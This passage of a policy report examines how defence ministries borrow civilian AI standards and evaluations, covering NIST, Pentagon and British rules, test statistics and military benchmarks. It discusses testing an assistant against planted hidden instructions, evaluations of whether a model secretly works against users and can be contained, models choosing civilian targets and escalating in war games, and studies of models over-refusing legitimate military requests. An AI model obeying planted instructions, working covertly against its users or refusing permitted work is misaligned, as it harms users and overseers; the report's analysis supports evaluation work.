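The results were mixed. The documents the DoD cancelled included MIL-STD-785, its standard for reliability programmes, which it dropped in 1998. A decade later a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that many new systems did badly in operational tests because they broke down too often or were too hard to maintain. The task force linked these problems to the reliability work that programmes had given up since the reforms. The memorandum was not solely to blame, since the DoD had also cut its testing staff. Still, commercial practice did not automatically supply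 what the military standard had required. The department ended the waiver rule in 2005 and later worked with industry on a new civilian reliability standard, published in 2008.

### Flight software

Aviation is a more encouraging case. Civil regulators usually approve aircraft software on the basis of DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 by the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart. Developers first assess what would happen if the software failed, and this determines how many objectives it has to meet. Level A software, whose failure would probably cause a fatal crash, has to meet 71, while level D software, whose failure would be a minor nuisance, has to meet 26.

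Level A testing is demanding because testers have to show that every condition in every decision in the program can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a rule lets the brakes engage only when the aircraft is on the ground and the wheels are turning, testers have to show that changing either condition alone can change the result.

Civil regulators cannot impose DO-178C, the civil aviation standard for airborne software, on an air force, because the international convention on civil aviation does not apply to military aircraft. Air forces use it anyway, usually as one accepted method alongside their own airworthiness criteria. They buy from the same avionics companies as the airlines and fly through the same airspace, and many of their transports and tankers began as airliners.

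The US Air Force relied partly on civilian certification for its KC-46 tanker, which Boeing developed from the 767. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the modified aircraft in 2017 and its refuelling and mission equipment in 2018, which spared the air force much work. But the crew members who steer the refuelling boom watch it through cameras, and in some light they could not see the other aircraft well enough, so Boeing had to redesign the camera system. The FAA had assessed whether the equipment was safe to fly with, not whether a crew could refuel a fighter with it.

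DO-178C would be hard to extend to much of modern AI. Developers who follow it trace code back to written requirements, and nobody can do that with the millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network.

### Exemptions from environmental law

In 2002 a federal court ordered the US Navy to stop live-fire training on Farallon de Medinilla, a small Pacific island, because the exercises killed migratory birds without a permit. Congress responded within months by exempting military readiness activities from that requirement. The next year it also loosened the rules on marine mammals and endangered species for the armed forces. It let the defence secretary exempt an activity from the marine mammal law for up to two years at a time, and the Pentagon used this power for naval sonar.

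Congress declined to give the forces similar relief from laws on air pollution and hazardous waste, and the Navy still needs permits for much of its sonar training.

Unlike the other cases, environmental law was binding from the start, so its outcome counts more heavily against the view that a legal duty would settle the question of military AI. A judge could halt naval training, which gave the Navy a strong reason to seek an exemption, and it had the political support to get one. The authorising officials in the cybersecurity case can also order a halt, but they work for the department and can weigh a mission against a risk. Their power has lasted longer, perhaps because it threatens commanders less.

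### Which conditions hold for AI?

Shared suppliers helped militaries adopt civilian standards in cybersecurity and aviation, where companies had already done much of the work of meeting them for civilian customers. The same is true when an army licenses a commercial language model, but much less so for an attack drone's guidance software, which may have no civilian customers.

Defence agencies have only a partial role in writing civilian AI standards. NIST's AI testing centre is supposed to coordinate with the DoD on evaluation methods, and UK AISI works with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, so defence officials can give input. The cybersecurity task force went further. Defence and intelligence agencies put their names to a single catalogue, which made it hard for them to dismiss it as somebody else's idea. The reliability problems after 1994 suggest a second reason to involve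 defence officials, which is that they know which military needs a commercial standard leaves out.

The savings are plausible but unproven. If a civilian institute has already tested whether a model helps people make chemical weapons, the armed services don't each have to repeat the test. The savings are smaller when a test concerns a particular military use, because the services have to do that work themselves. CMMC also suggests that support can fade when suppliers the ministry wants to keep have to bear the costs.

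Since September, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) has required DoD organisations to set measurable performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, "aligned to applicable NIST or other appropriate industry standards on AI". This internal order is much looser than the 2014 one, which named the catalogue, the rating method and the assessment procedures. An office that dislikes NIST's approach can choose an industry standard instead, and it can also request an exception.

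The power to refuse is the weakest of the five. An authorising official can already keep an AI system off military networks on security grounds, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) explains how to apply the risk management rules to such systems. But a system can be secure against tampering and still give poor answers. The 2026 instruction leaves each organisation to set its own performance benchmarks and to verify before deployment that the system meets them. Independent testers report on the programmes under their oversight, but this does not give them a veto.

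Slow adoption is also a problem for AI, though it wasn't in the older cases. The cybersecurity transfer took more than five years of joint work, then a three-and-a-half-year transition. That was tolerable because a rule about failed logins goes out of date slowly, but a test written for one frontier model may be too easy for its successor.

NIST may have found a quicker way to get its standards adopted by the DoD. It is writing "overlays" for AI, which are ready-made selections of controls from a catalogue the DoD already uses, and in January it released a draft outline for predictive AI (NIST, 2026). Organisations can adopt "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like, but the DoD could make an overlay compulsory through its existing rules without negotiating a new framework.

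## Which civilian AI standards have defence ministries taken into their own rules?

Defence ministries have mostly borrowed civilian ways of describing and recording AI risk. The DoD built a voluntary toolkit partly on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Britain's Ministry of Defence wrote its AI principles with a civilian advisory body and later ordered its projects to apply them. None of these documents is as demanding as the DoD's cybersecurity order of 2014. No ministry appears to have published a case of changing, delaying or stopping an AI system because of such a document.

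### NIST's four functions

NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. The computer security framework that the DoD adopted in 2014 has almost the same name, but under that one an official approves or refuses a system.

The framework consists mainly of 72 short statements of what an organisation should achieve, grouped under four functions:

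- *Govern* concerns the organisation itself: who answers for AI risks, how staff are trained and how the organisation retires old systems.
- *Map* concerns the setting: what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm.
- *Measure* covers testing and monitoring. NIST wants people who did not build the system to take part in regular assessments.
- *Manage* covers the decisions that follow, including whether to go ahead at all and how to switch the system off if it misbehaves.

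Under "map", the army with the chat assistant for intelligence reports would note that analysts rely on the summaries and that an enemy may have written some of the source documents. Under "measure", testers would plant hidden instructions and count how often the assistant obeys them. Under "manage", an officer would decide whether 40 failures in 500 tests are acceptable. Under "govern", the army should already have decided who that officer is and whether she has the authority to say no.

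The framework has no pass mark. An army that fields the assistant despite the 40 failures can still claim to have followed all four functions, as long as somebody weighed the result and recorded the decision. This makes the framework easy for a defence ministry to adopt, but we can infer little from adoption alone about what the ministry will field.

### What the Pentagon's toolkit kept and left out

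The Pentagon's central AI office, then called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), released its Responsible AI (RAI) Toolkit in November 2023. The launch notice, CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), calls it a "voluntary process". CDAO's summary of the toolkit, *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, lists NIST's framework as one of the toolkit's main sources. The others are IEEE 7000, an engineering association's standard on ethical concerns in system design, and earlier worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon.

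The toolkit is organised into six steps, with the acronym SHIELD, rather than NIST's four functions: set foundations, hone operationalizations, improve and innovate, evaluate status, log for traceability, and detect through continuous monitoring. Setting foundations corresponds roughly to NIST's "map", evaluating status to "measure", and improvement and monitoring mostly to "manage". Teams write "statements of concern", short factual descriptions of what could go wrong, and use them to plan fixes. The toolkit also assigns each question to a role, so that a programme manager doesn't have to answer them all.

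Much of the practical material comes from industry. The DoD's Responsible AI (RAI) Toolkit lists more than 70 tools, most of them open-source products that companies already use. CDAO's *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit* includes model cards among its examples. Model cards are short records of what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. Google researchers had proposed them for civilian models some years earlier.

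The DoD made two main changes. It tied every element to its five ethical principles of 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It also wrote a separate guide to sources of risk, which adds operational and political factors to the technical ones. Privacy, which NIST lists as a feature of trustworthy AI, is not a separate principle among the DoD's five.

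The toolkit's omissions matter more than what it took from NIST. The first version covered what CDAO called technological governance and left organisational governance, which is central to NIST's "govern" function, to later versions. The toolkit is also a self-assessment. NIST wants people from outside the development team to be involved, but a Pentagon team could complete all six steps without anyone else reading the result.

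The rules are a little stricter for weapons. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin 2026), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, notes that the DoD's directive on autonomy in weapons requires AI in such systems to be consistent with the ethical principles and with the strategy that produced the toolkit. The toolkit can help a weapons programme meet this requirement, but the programme may meet it in another way.

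### Is the toolkit still in use?

The toolkit is still available under a new name, but the DoD has published no figures on how many teams use it. CDAO added a version for generative AI in December 2024 (*GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo*, 2024). The department's chief of Responsible AI was still promoting the toolkit in September 2025. *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (Johnson, 2025) presents it as a way to document an assurance case and lists a mapping to NIST's framework among its features.

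CDAO then began to change the toolkit's name. On the toolkit's site, CDAO calls it the "Reliable" AI Toolkit, which keeps the initials. A separate page exists in two undated versions. In the one that is probably earlier, CDAO offers help with "potential risks and ethical considerations". In the other, CDAO calls the product the AI Assurance Toolkit and mentions only the risks. Both versions still refer to the department's AI ethical principles and describe a self-evaluation.

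The new wording fits a change in policy. In January 2026 the department issued an AI strategy whose section on responsible AI was subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", as Defense One (2026) reported. The accompanying memorandum ordered CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it, according to R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. By then the office no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary and had become part of the research and engineering branch. Some analysts warned that this could sideline it, but a senior CDAO official told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had helped it work faster.

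CDAO planned to work with NIST to turn CDAO's risk guide into a DoD-specific AI risk management framework in the 2024 fiscal year, but the department does not seem to have published it. The framework would have been the closest parallel to the joint cybersecurity catalogue. The department's software rules of September 2026 instead let offices choose between NIST's standards and industry ones. CDAO's official *AI Assurance* page has carried only the words "Coming Soon".

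CDAO also offers the toolkit only on networks for unclassified information, at two security levels. A team on a secret programme could copy the questions onto its own network, but the online tool was not built for classified work, where mistakes are likely to do the most harm.

### JSP 936, Britain's compulsory directive

The UK Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It is an internal rulebook, and the part labelled a directive is binding within defence. It "mandates the application of ambitious, safe and responsible practices" in all defence projects that include AI. It covers payroll tools as well as targeting aids, so its scope is wider than that of the American weapons directive.

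The civilian contribution came earlier, in the five principles that JSP 936 puts into practice. The ministry developed them with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a civilian government advisory body, and published them in June 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Nine months later the British government published AI principles for civilian regulators. These overlap heavily with the defence list but add "contestability and redress", the chance for someone harmed by an AI decision to challenge it. The omission is understandable for targeting, but the defence principles also govern software that might rank soldiers for promotion.

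Officials inside the ministry check compliance. According to Goussac and Boulanin, each command and component organisation has nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure it has suitable processes and policies. This gives outsiders somebody to question, which the American toolkit does not. But the officers work for the organisations whose projects they oversee, and having a process is a weaker requirement than showing that a particular system works.

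The ministry is building some capacity to test AI models. In November 2025 its Defence AI Centre began a pilot of the AI Model Arena, a platform developed with the British company Advai, which evaluates models against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. If the ministry used the platform before buying models, it could change tests and perhaps decisions, the two kinds of influence that count here. The platform is still a pilot, and the ministry has not published a list of models that did badly in it.

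### Japan's guideline for research projects

In June 2025, Japan's Ministry of Defense issued a guideline for research and development of defence equipment that contains AI. It does not cover AI that the forces buy ready-made. Officials first sort projects by risk. A missile that uses AI to identify its target is high-risk because the AI's output affects what the weapon destroys. High-risk projects go through a legal and policy review, in which the ministry checks that humans stay involved and that the weapon can comply with international law. They then go through a technical review.

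The technical review covers much of the same ground as the AI Guidelines for Business that Japan's civilian ministries published in 2024, including safety, fairness, transparency and accountability. Defence officials may not have copied the civilian text, since nearly every AI policy in the world had such a list by 2025. The legal review is more clearly a military addition. Goussac and Boulanin found that Japan's defence guideline makes lawfulness a separate principle, unlike the French, American and British defence principles of 2019 to 2022.

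Although it is only a guideline, it gives the ministry a point at which to halt a project before anyone builds the weapon. But the ministry reviews its own projects and has not named any that failed. The guideline is also new, so the lack of known refusals is still weak evidence about its effect.

### Standards without an enforcer: the European Defence Agency and NATO

The European Defence Agency helps EU governments develop military equipment together but cannot tell an army what to field, so its 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI in defence is advisory. The paper draws on European standardisation work and on standards from ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies. ISO and IEC have one standard for AI terms, another for the stages of a system's life, and a third for how an organisation should manage its AI. Outside auditors can certify companies against the third.

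European standards bodies are writing some of their AI standards to help companies comply with the AI Act, which exempts military systems. If defence ministries use the same standards in their contracts, suppliers will follow them for military work too. This would be spillover in the strict sense. But each ministry must choose to do this, and the white paper provides for no inspector to check whether it has.

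NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021, including lawfulness, reliability and the mitigation of bias. They resemble the American defence principles more than any civilian standard. In February 2023 NATO said its Data and AI Review Board would write a certification standard by the end of that year, so that projects could show they met the principles. Members could enforce the principles by refusing to buy systems without a certificate. NATO has not publicly named a national system that passed or failed.

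### Do the principles reach the contract?

A supplier must meet the terms of its contract, so a principle left out of the contract may have little effect on the product. Goussac and Boulanin studied how principles get into contracts in the United States, Britain and Ukraine, using public documents, interviews and a closed workshop. They concluded that it "remains difficult to establish" how states apply their commitments in the new, faster buying procedures.

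The US Department of Defense's 2022 strategy for responsible AI called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring, and what a supplier must do if the department cannot use a system in line with its principles. CDAO later said that such language would join the toolkit "in the near future". However, the standard clause that the department ordered in January 2026 requires suppliers of AI services to accept "any lawful use" of their products, and does not cover the subjects listed in the 2022 strategy.

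Fast procurement makes the gap harder to close. The DoD's 2023 Replicator initiative aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Officials insisted that existing policies on ethics and testing still applied, but the SIPRI paper found no explanation in public documents of how a programme would fit the reviews into that time. Britain's 2024 procurement model limits digital programmes to three years and does not explain how officials should apply the commitment to responsible AI when buying.

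Ukraine has gone furthest in letting soldiers choose their own equipment. Units can buy directly from an online market with more than 1,000 products, run by Brave1, a state initiative. Products reportedly must pass a legal and ethical review first, but few details are public. The government has said it does not intend to regulate AI in defence. A country under invasion has reason to accept more risk from a new drone, because having no drone is also dangerous. That reason is weaker for a ministry in peacetime that only wants to buy faster.

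Goussac and Boulanin want ministries to turn principles into acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, test protocols and lists of records a supplier must hand over. For the chat assistant, a contract could require that it obey no more than one in 1,000 planted instructions. They also warn that the buyer needs its own testers, or an outside firm it trusts, to check a supplier's assurances. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025), law professor Ashley Deeks similarly advises Australia's defence department to use contracts that give it a good view of a supplier's data, training process and known limitations.

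The SIPRI study leaves out logistics, personnel and other support work, where civilian standards should be easiest to reuse. Its findings may therefore be too pessimistic about the military reuse of civilian standards overall. But the study does cover the military uses of AI that critics such as Schaake worry about most.

### What practitioners say is missing

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) brought officials, companies and researchers together in Geneva in March 2025. Afina and Mannsperger write in *Benchmark II*, one of the institute's reports on the conference, that participants had no agreed account of an AI system's life cycle. Without one, a company may think its responsibility ends at delivery while the army expects it to retest the model after every update. There is also no systematic account of who is responsible at each stage. ISO and IEC already have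 a standard on the AI life cycle, so the main problem is a lack of agreement to use one.

A speaker from Advai, the company behind Britain's Model Arena, distinguished three kinds of testing that buyers can easily confuse. Reliability testing checks whether a system performs as the supplier claims. Robustness testing checks whether it still performs when conditions differ from its training data, for example in snow or among ruined buildings. Security testing checks whether an enemy can fool it. These tests require different skills, and a system can pass one and fail another, so a ministry whose rules say only that "the system shall be reliable" leaves unclear which kind of testing it wants.

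Civilian standards also tend to assess one system at a time, but armies combine AI from several companies and countries. Conference participants doubted that testing the parts separately could predict how the combination would behave. Priorities also differ between uses. For a tabletop exercise on procurement, UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) considers assurance separately for electronic warfare, surveillance swarms and decision support.

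The Dutch experience suggests that rules often come after use. Tens of thousands of military personnel had begun using public language models that were not designed for sensitive government information, and the defence ministry responded by developing a version cut off from the internet. Concern about leaks seems to have prompted this change in what soldiers use, and there is no sign that a civilian AI standard did.

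### The case for borrowing, and the problem of shared words

*AI Governance for Military Decision Making* (2025), by the LinkedIn researcher Osonde Osoba, proposes a minimal governance standard for AI used in decisions to go to war, adapted from private-sector practice. Companies have already had to work out how large organisations can use opaque models and still hold people responsible. Osoba doubts that technical explanations of a model's output will solve this problem in the military. He puts more weight on routines that build a "culture of accountability", and thinks even a sparse programme could help.

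His argument explains why a voluntary checklist might be worth having. A team that has to write down its concerns may notice a fault it would otherwise have missed, and investigators can use the record if something goes wrong. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) goes further and makes governance part of deciding whether a military AI system is ready. A programme could meet this criterion by following standards such as NIST's and providing evidence such as a certificate from an independent test organisation.

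Osoba, as summarised in Erskine, also warns that a slow review process could delay a state's decisions so much that an enemy would fear retaliation less. This is a fair concern about reviews during a crisis. It applies much less to tests that an army runs months before it fields a system, and most of the borrowed standards concern that earlier stage.

The more serious objection is that ministries can adopt the words without changing their practice. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy magazine, "responsible AI" is very open to interpretation and isn't the same thing as governance. Even close allies word their rules differently. The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and Britain for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Neither phrase defines "appropriate", so an officer who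 approves each strike after ten seconds could arguably satisfy either.

Defence ministries may keep their important AI rules secret. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defence out of its survey partly because outsiders can't distinguish an unpublished rule from the absence of one. A ministry could still publish how many systems it had sent back under secret rules without naming the systems.

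A defence ministry can also drop ethical language without dropping the practice. When the Pentagon renamed its toolkit, "ethical considerations" disappeared from the description, but the tool remained available, with the same basic purpose and the same reliance on self-assessment. Any improvement its questions had brought to systems could therefore continue, and if teams were already ignoring them, removing the phrase made no difference.

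## Do civilian AI evaluations measure what a military needs to know?

Civilian AI evaluations measure only part of what a military needs to know. They can show what information a model can provide, how easily someone can trick it and how much its answers vary from one run to the next. A military also needs to know whether the whole system does a particular job when the military's own operators use it, in conditions that an enemy will try to make worse. Researchers have recently adapted civilian tests to military questions and found serious faults in the models, but they mostly tested answers to written prompts, with no soldier using those answers.

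### One assistant, two tests

A civilian institute and an army test unit would approach the chat assistant for intelligence reports differently at almost every step.

| Step | Civilian evaluation | TEVV |
|---|---|---|
| Set the question | What can the model do, or what can someone make it do? | Does the assistant summarise reports well enough for this headquarters? |
| Choose what to test | The model by itself | The model with its settings, documents, network and users |
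| Choose the conditions | The same questions for every model | The reports, workload and radio links that the staff expect |
| Add an adversary | Testers try to draw out harmful answers | Testers act as an enemy who jams links and plants false reports |
| Score the result | A percentage, often set beside other models or people | Whether the assistant meets each written requirement |
| Act on it | The developer adjusts the model | An official accepts, restricts or rejects the system |

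The second column leaves out much of what the DoD's software policy requires programmes to test. According to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), a programme's test strategy has to cover operational effectiveness, suitability, interoperability, survivability and cyber survivability. Roughly, testers ask whether a unit can do its job with the system, keep it running, connect it to other equipment and go on using it under attack. The answers depend on more than the model. For example, an assistant could lead every public ranking and still be unsuitable because each summary takes four minutes over a satellite link.

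Civilian testers can put dozens of models through the same questions, and repeat the test when a new model appears, because they don't test for a specific job. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST platform of this kind, unveiled in July 2026, that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data. An army could use such grades to draw up a shortlist, but it would still have to test the system it meant to field.

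### "A weak substitute"

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to defence ministries relying on civilian methods at all. The two work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and call capability evaluations and red-teaming a "weak substitute" for TEVV. (Red-teaming here means deliberate attempts to make a model produce harmful output.)

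Their argument starts from the meaning of "safety". Engineers call a system safe when it does not cause unacceptable harm in a stated use. A system can fail this standard even when it does exactly what its designers intended. AI developers more often test whether a model follows human intentions or could help someone misuse it. A targeting aid might do well on both tests and still endanger civilians, because nobody has examined how it performs with bad data in a crowded town.

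Khlaaf and Myers West then argue that testers can't verify a system without requirements specific to its use. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against airworthiness rules for that kind of aircraft, and no regulator certifies a "generic" vehicle for air, road and sea. They see general benchmarks as an attempt at this kind of generic certification, with scores on puzzles standing in for performance in intelligence work or target acquisition.

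They also think AI developers borrowed the wrong technique when they took red teaming from cybersecurity, where a red team stages an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. The TEVV method closest to what AI developers do is boundary testing, which tests a system at the limits of what it should handle. Testers might give the chat assistant a 300-page report, half of it in dialect and garbled in transmission.

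One of their examples shows how a system can fail because its designers measured the wrong thing. The Israeli military used an algorithm that estimated how many civilians were in an area from data on nearby phone masts. It did not account for phones that were switched off or for children without phones. Testing the arithmetic would not have caught this, but comparing the estimates with actual numbers of people might have.

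The case against general benchmarks is convincing when the decision is whether to field something. It is less convincing against red-teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, treats AI red-teaming as a subset of TEVV, so the mistake would be to do it alone. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves allow that capability evaluations can be useful when testers bring systematic safety thinking to them. (Their related charge, that developers are weakening the accepted thresholds of risk, concerns who sets the limits rather than how to test.)

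They go further and reject average human performance as a pass mark, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a good reason not to field a system merely because it makes fewer mistakes than an analyst. But a commander who has to choose between the assistant and an exhausted analyst would still want to know which makes fewer mistakes.

### What TEVV takes for granted

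Defence testers developed TEVV for systems with a fixed specification and known inner workings. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), a survey of how researchers test AI, reports that TEVV can give bounds or guarantees on performance, which other approaches can't. But testers must understand a system deeply to produce these guarantees or bounds, and they often don't understand general-purpose AI that well. The survey found that TEVV was one of the least common approaches at recent AI venues.

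This is a problem for Khlaaf and Myers West, because their preferred method is hardest to apply to the models that worry them most. They could fairly reply that a military should not deploy what it can't verify. But defence ministries are deploying general models anyway, so someone has to work out how to test them.

The problem grows with agentic AI, meaning models that plan and carry out a series of actions using other software. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) compares 240 testing practices with seven properties of such systems and identifies eight assumptions behind the practices that agentic AI can violate. Test results also go out of date when a system changes in service. If the army tests the assistant in February and the supplier updates its model in March, the results describe the old version.

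Khlaaf and Myers West point out that errors can also accumulate when one AI system feeds another. Suppose software transcribes an intercepted call, translates it and summarises it. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, each step would score well when tested alone, but the final summary would be right only about 86% of the time.

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) suggests combining the two traditions by running two kinds of frontier-model evaluation during developmental testing, normally the first stage of a defence programme, where engineers look for faults in a controlled setting. The evaluations would test whether a model secretly works against its users and whether safeguards would contain it if it did. Only models that seemed reliable and governable enough would go on to operational testing with real users.

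Using civilian methods before military ones is sensible, because a laboratory test is cheaper than an exercise and a failure there harms nobody. This order also answers much of the complaint about substitution, since the civilian methods wouldn't replace the military ones. But somebody would still have to set a numerical threshold for "enough".

### What 300 clean runs prove

If testers plant a hidden instruction in each of 300 reports and the assistant ignores them all, the result supports only a fairly modest claim.

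If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 runs, the bound is about 1%. An assistant that obeyed one in every 200 planted instructions would still pass all 300 runs about 22% of the time.

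Safety engineers often need much lower failure rates. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce the Safety Integrity Levels, a scale that limits how often a safety function may fail when needed. The last column applies the 3/n rule to the upper limit of each level.

| Level | Permitted failures per demand | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | about 300 |
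| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | about 30,000 |

A contract that let the assistant obey at most one planted instruction in 1,000 would therefore require about 3,000 tests without a failure. If the assistant failed once, the army would need about 4,700 tests in total to support the same claim.

The runs also have to be independent, and many are not. Asking one question 300 times mostly shows how the model handles that question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models but based its statistics on the 151 underlying scenarios, because answers to versions of the same scenario tend to be similar.

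Even a perfect calculation applies only to conditions like those in the test. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They add that a weapon could fail in the tropics, even with tropical training data, if the army validated it only in temperate Europe and kept tuning it to perform well there.

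An enemy makes this worse by deliberately choosing conditions that cause failures. If one wording in 1,000 fools the assistant and the enemy discovers it, every hostile report will contain that wording, and the measured rate of 0.1% will no longer predict how often such reports fool the assistant. This is a good argument for red-teaming, despite its faults, because red-teamers also search for the wording that works.

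### The 99% detector that is usually wrong

Suppose software that looks for targets has 99% sensitivity, so it flags 99% of true targets, and 99% specificity, so it ignores 99% of everything else. The software checks 100,000 objects seen by a drone, of which one in 1,000 is an enemy vehicle.

If 100 of 100,000 objects are enemy vehicles, the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless objects, which is 999. Only 99 of its 1,098 alerts are correct, or about 9%.

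On a benchmark where half the images showed enemy vehicles, the same detector would be right in 99% of its alerts. The two figures differ because the proportion of targets differs, and that proportion depends on where and when the army flies the drone. On a road where one vehicle in ten belonged to the enemy, about 92% of the alerts would be right.

Improving sensitivity barely helps, because even a detector that never missed a target would be right in only 9.1% of its alerts. Raising specificity to 99.9% would bring the figure to about 50%. Using a second detector, as accurate as the original, to check each alert could raise it to about 91%, but only if the two detectors' mistakes were independent. Detectors trained on similar images may well mistake the same tractor for a tank.

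The army also has to know what its operators do with the alerts, which a score for the detector alone cannot measure. An operator who spent ten seconds on each of the 1,098 alerts would need three hours, nearly all of it spent dismissing false alerts, and might by then be dismissing real targets too.

### Testing models on the law of war

Most of the recent military benchmarks test advice rather than detection. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains 519 multiple-choice questions based on the American law of war manual, material on rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. Claude, GPT and Gemini models turned each rule into a question, and people checked the answers against the source. The 21 models tested got between 81% and 95% right, where guessing among three options would give 33%. Models did best when they only had to recognise stated facts, such as signs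 of hostile intent, and worse when they had to weigh competing duties.

One question describes an attack on an important target that would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the attackers take feasible precautions. A commander presumably knows that rule already. She has to decide whether 15 deaths are excessive here, and the question doesn't test that.

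Johns and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out enemy deception, uncertain sensors and long-term planning, and they warn that a high score doesn't prove a model is ready for autonomous use. They still suggest that procurement officers use it to screen models. It would be a reasonable way to reject models that don't know the rules, but a passing score would be weak grounds for approving one.

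Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing an actual decision in *WARBENCH*. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names and asked nine models to propose a course of action. Military lawyers wrote checklists for judging whether each proposal respected the law. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92% of the time, and Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, only 31%. Knowing a rule and applying it are evidently different skills for models, as they are for people. One Llama 4 model answered 94% of the rule questions correctly in the first study, while one complied in 76% of cases in the second, though they may not have been the same version.

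Li and colleagues also tested conditions that civilian evaluators usually leave out. Performance fell sharply when they removed much of the intelligence. When they compressed Llama-3.2-3B to run on weaker hardware, its compliance dropped from 31% to 7.5%. An army that relied on test results for a full-size model could badly misjudge how a compressed version would perform in a vehicle.

Their scoring has a weakness because the three AI models that applied the lawyers' checklists were also among the nine being tested. Using majority votes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Military practice may help. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) applies the traditional methods of war-game umpires to evaluations that AI models grade, so test methods have also begun to move from military to civilian use.

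Testing a model on a single decision can also make it look better than testing it on a series of decisions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played states over many turns. All three models breached the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters by choosing civilian targets, at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also grew more tolerant of civilian deaths as a crisis went on, with Drinkall's average casualty measure rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

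### When a refusal counts as a failure

Civilian evaluators often count a model's refusal to discuss explosives or terrorist tactics as a success, but for a bomb disposal officer the same refusal is a fault.

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often models refuse military requests in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes models for the military and so has an interest in showing that general ones are unsuitable. US Army veterans wrote 221 requests that soldiers might realistically make and that a model might treat as unsafe. Refusal rates across 31 public models ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2%. DeepSeek R1 still answered only two-thirds of the requests.

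These figures are far higher than those of Johns and colleagues, who found that no model refused more than 1.7% of their questions. The choice of questions probably explains most of the gap. Johns and colleagues reviewed theirs to keep out violent content, while the veterans chose requests that were likely to cause trouble. Neither study shows how often a soldier would meet a refusal in an ordinary week, because that would require a random sample of real requests.

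A buyer choosing between leading models would also learn little from their refusal rates about which one respects the law. Li and colleagues go further and call refusals and lawful behaviour "completely decoupled", but their own numbers don't quite support this. Across all nine models, those that refused more also tended to comply with the law more, partly because the smallest models did little of either. The pattern disappears among the three best models. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 only 8.1%, yet Claude complied more often. The closed models all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the post-Soviet region, where the violence was similar.

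### War games and the bomb

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models play eight invented countries in simulated crises lasting 14 days, and every model showed sudden escalation. Later researchers have disagreed about how much this should worry a military.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with two simple changes. Lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls randomness, cut the average escalation score by up to 48%. A short instruction to think about de-escalation first cut it by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature.

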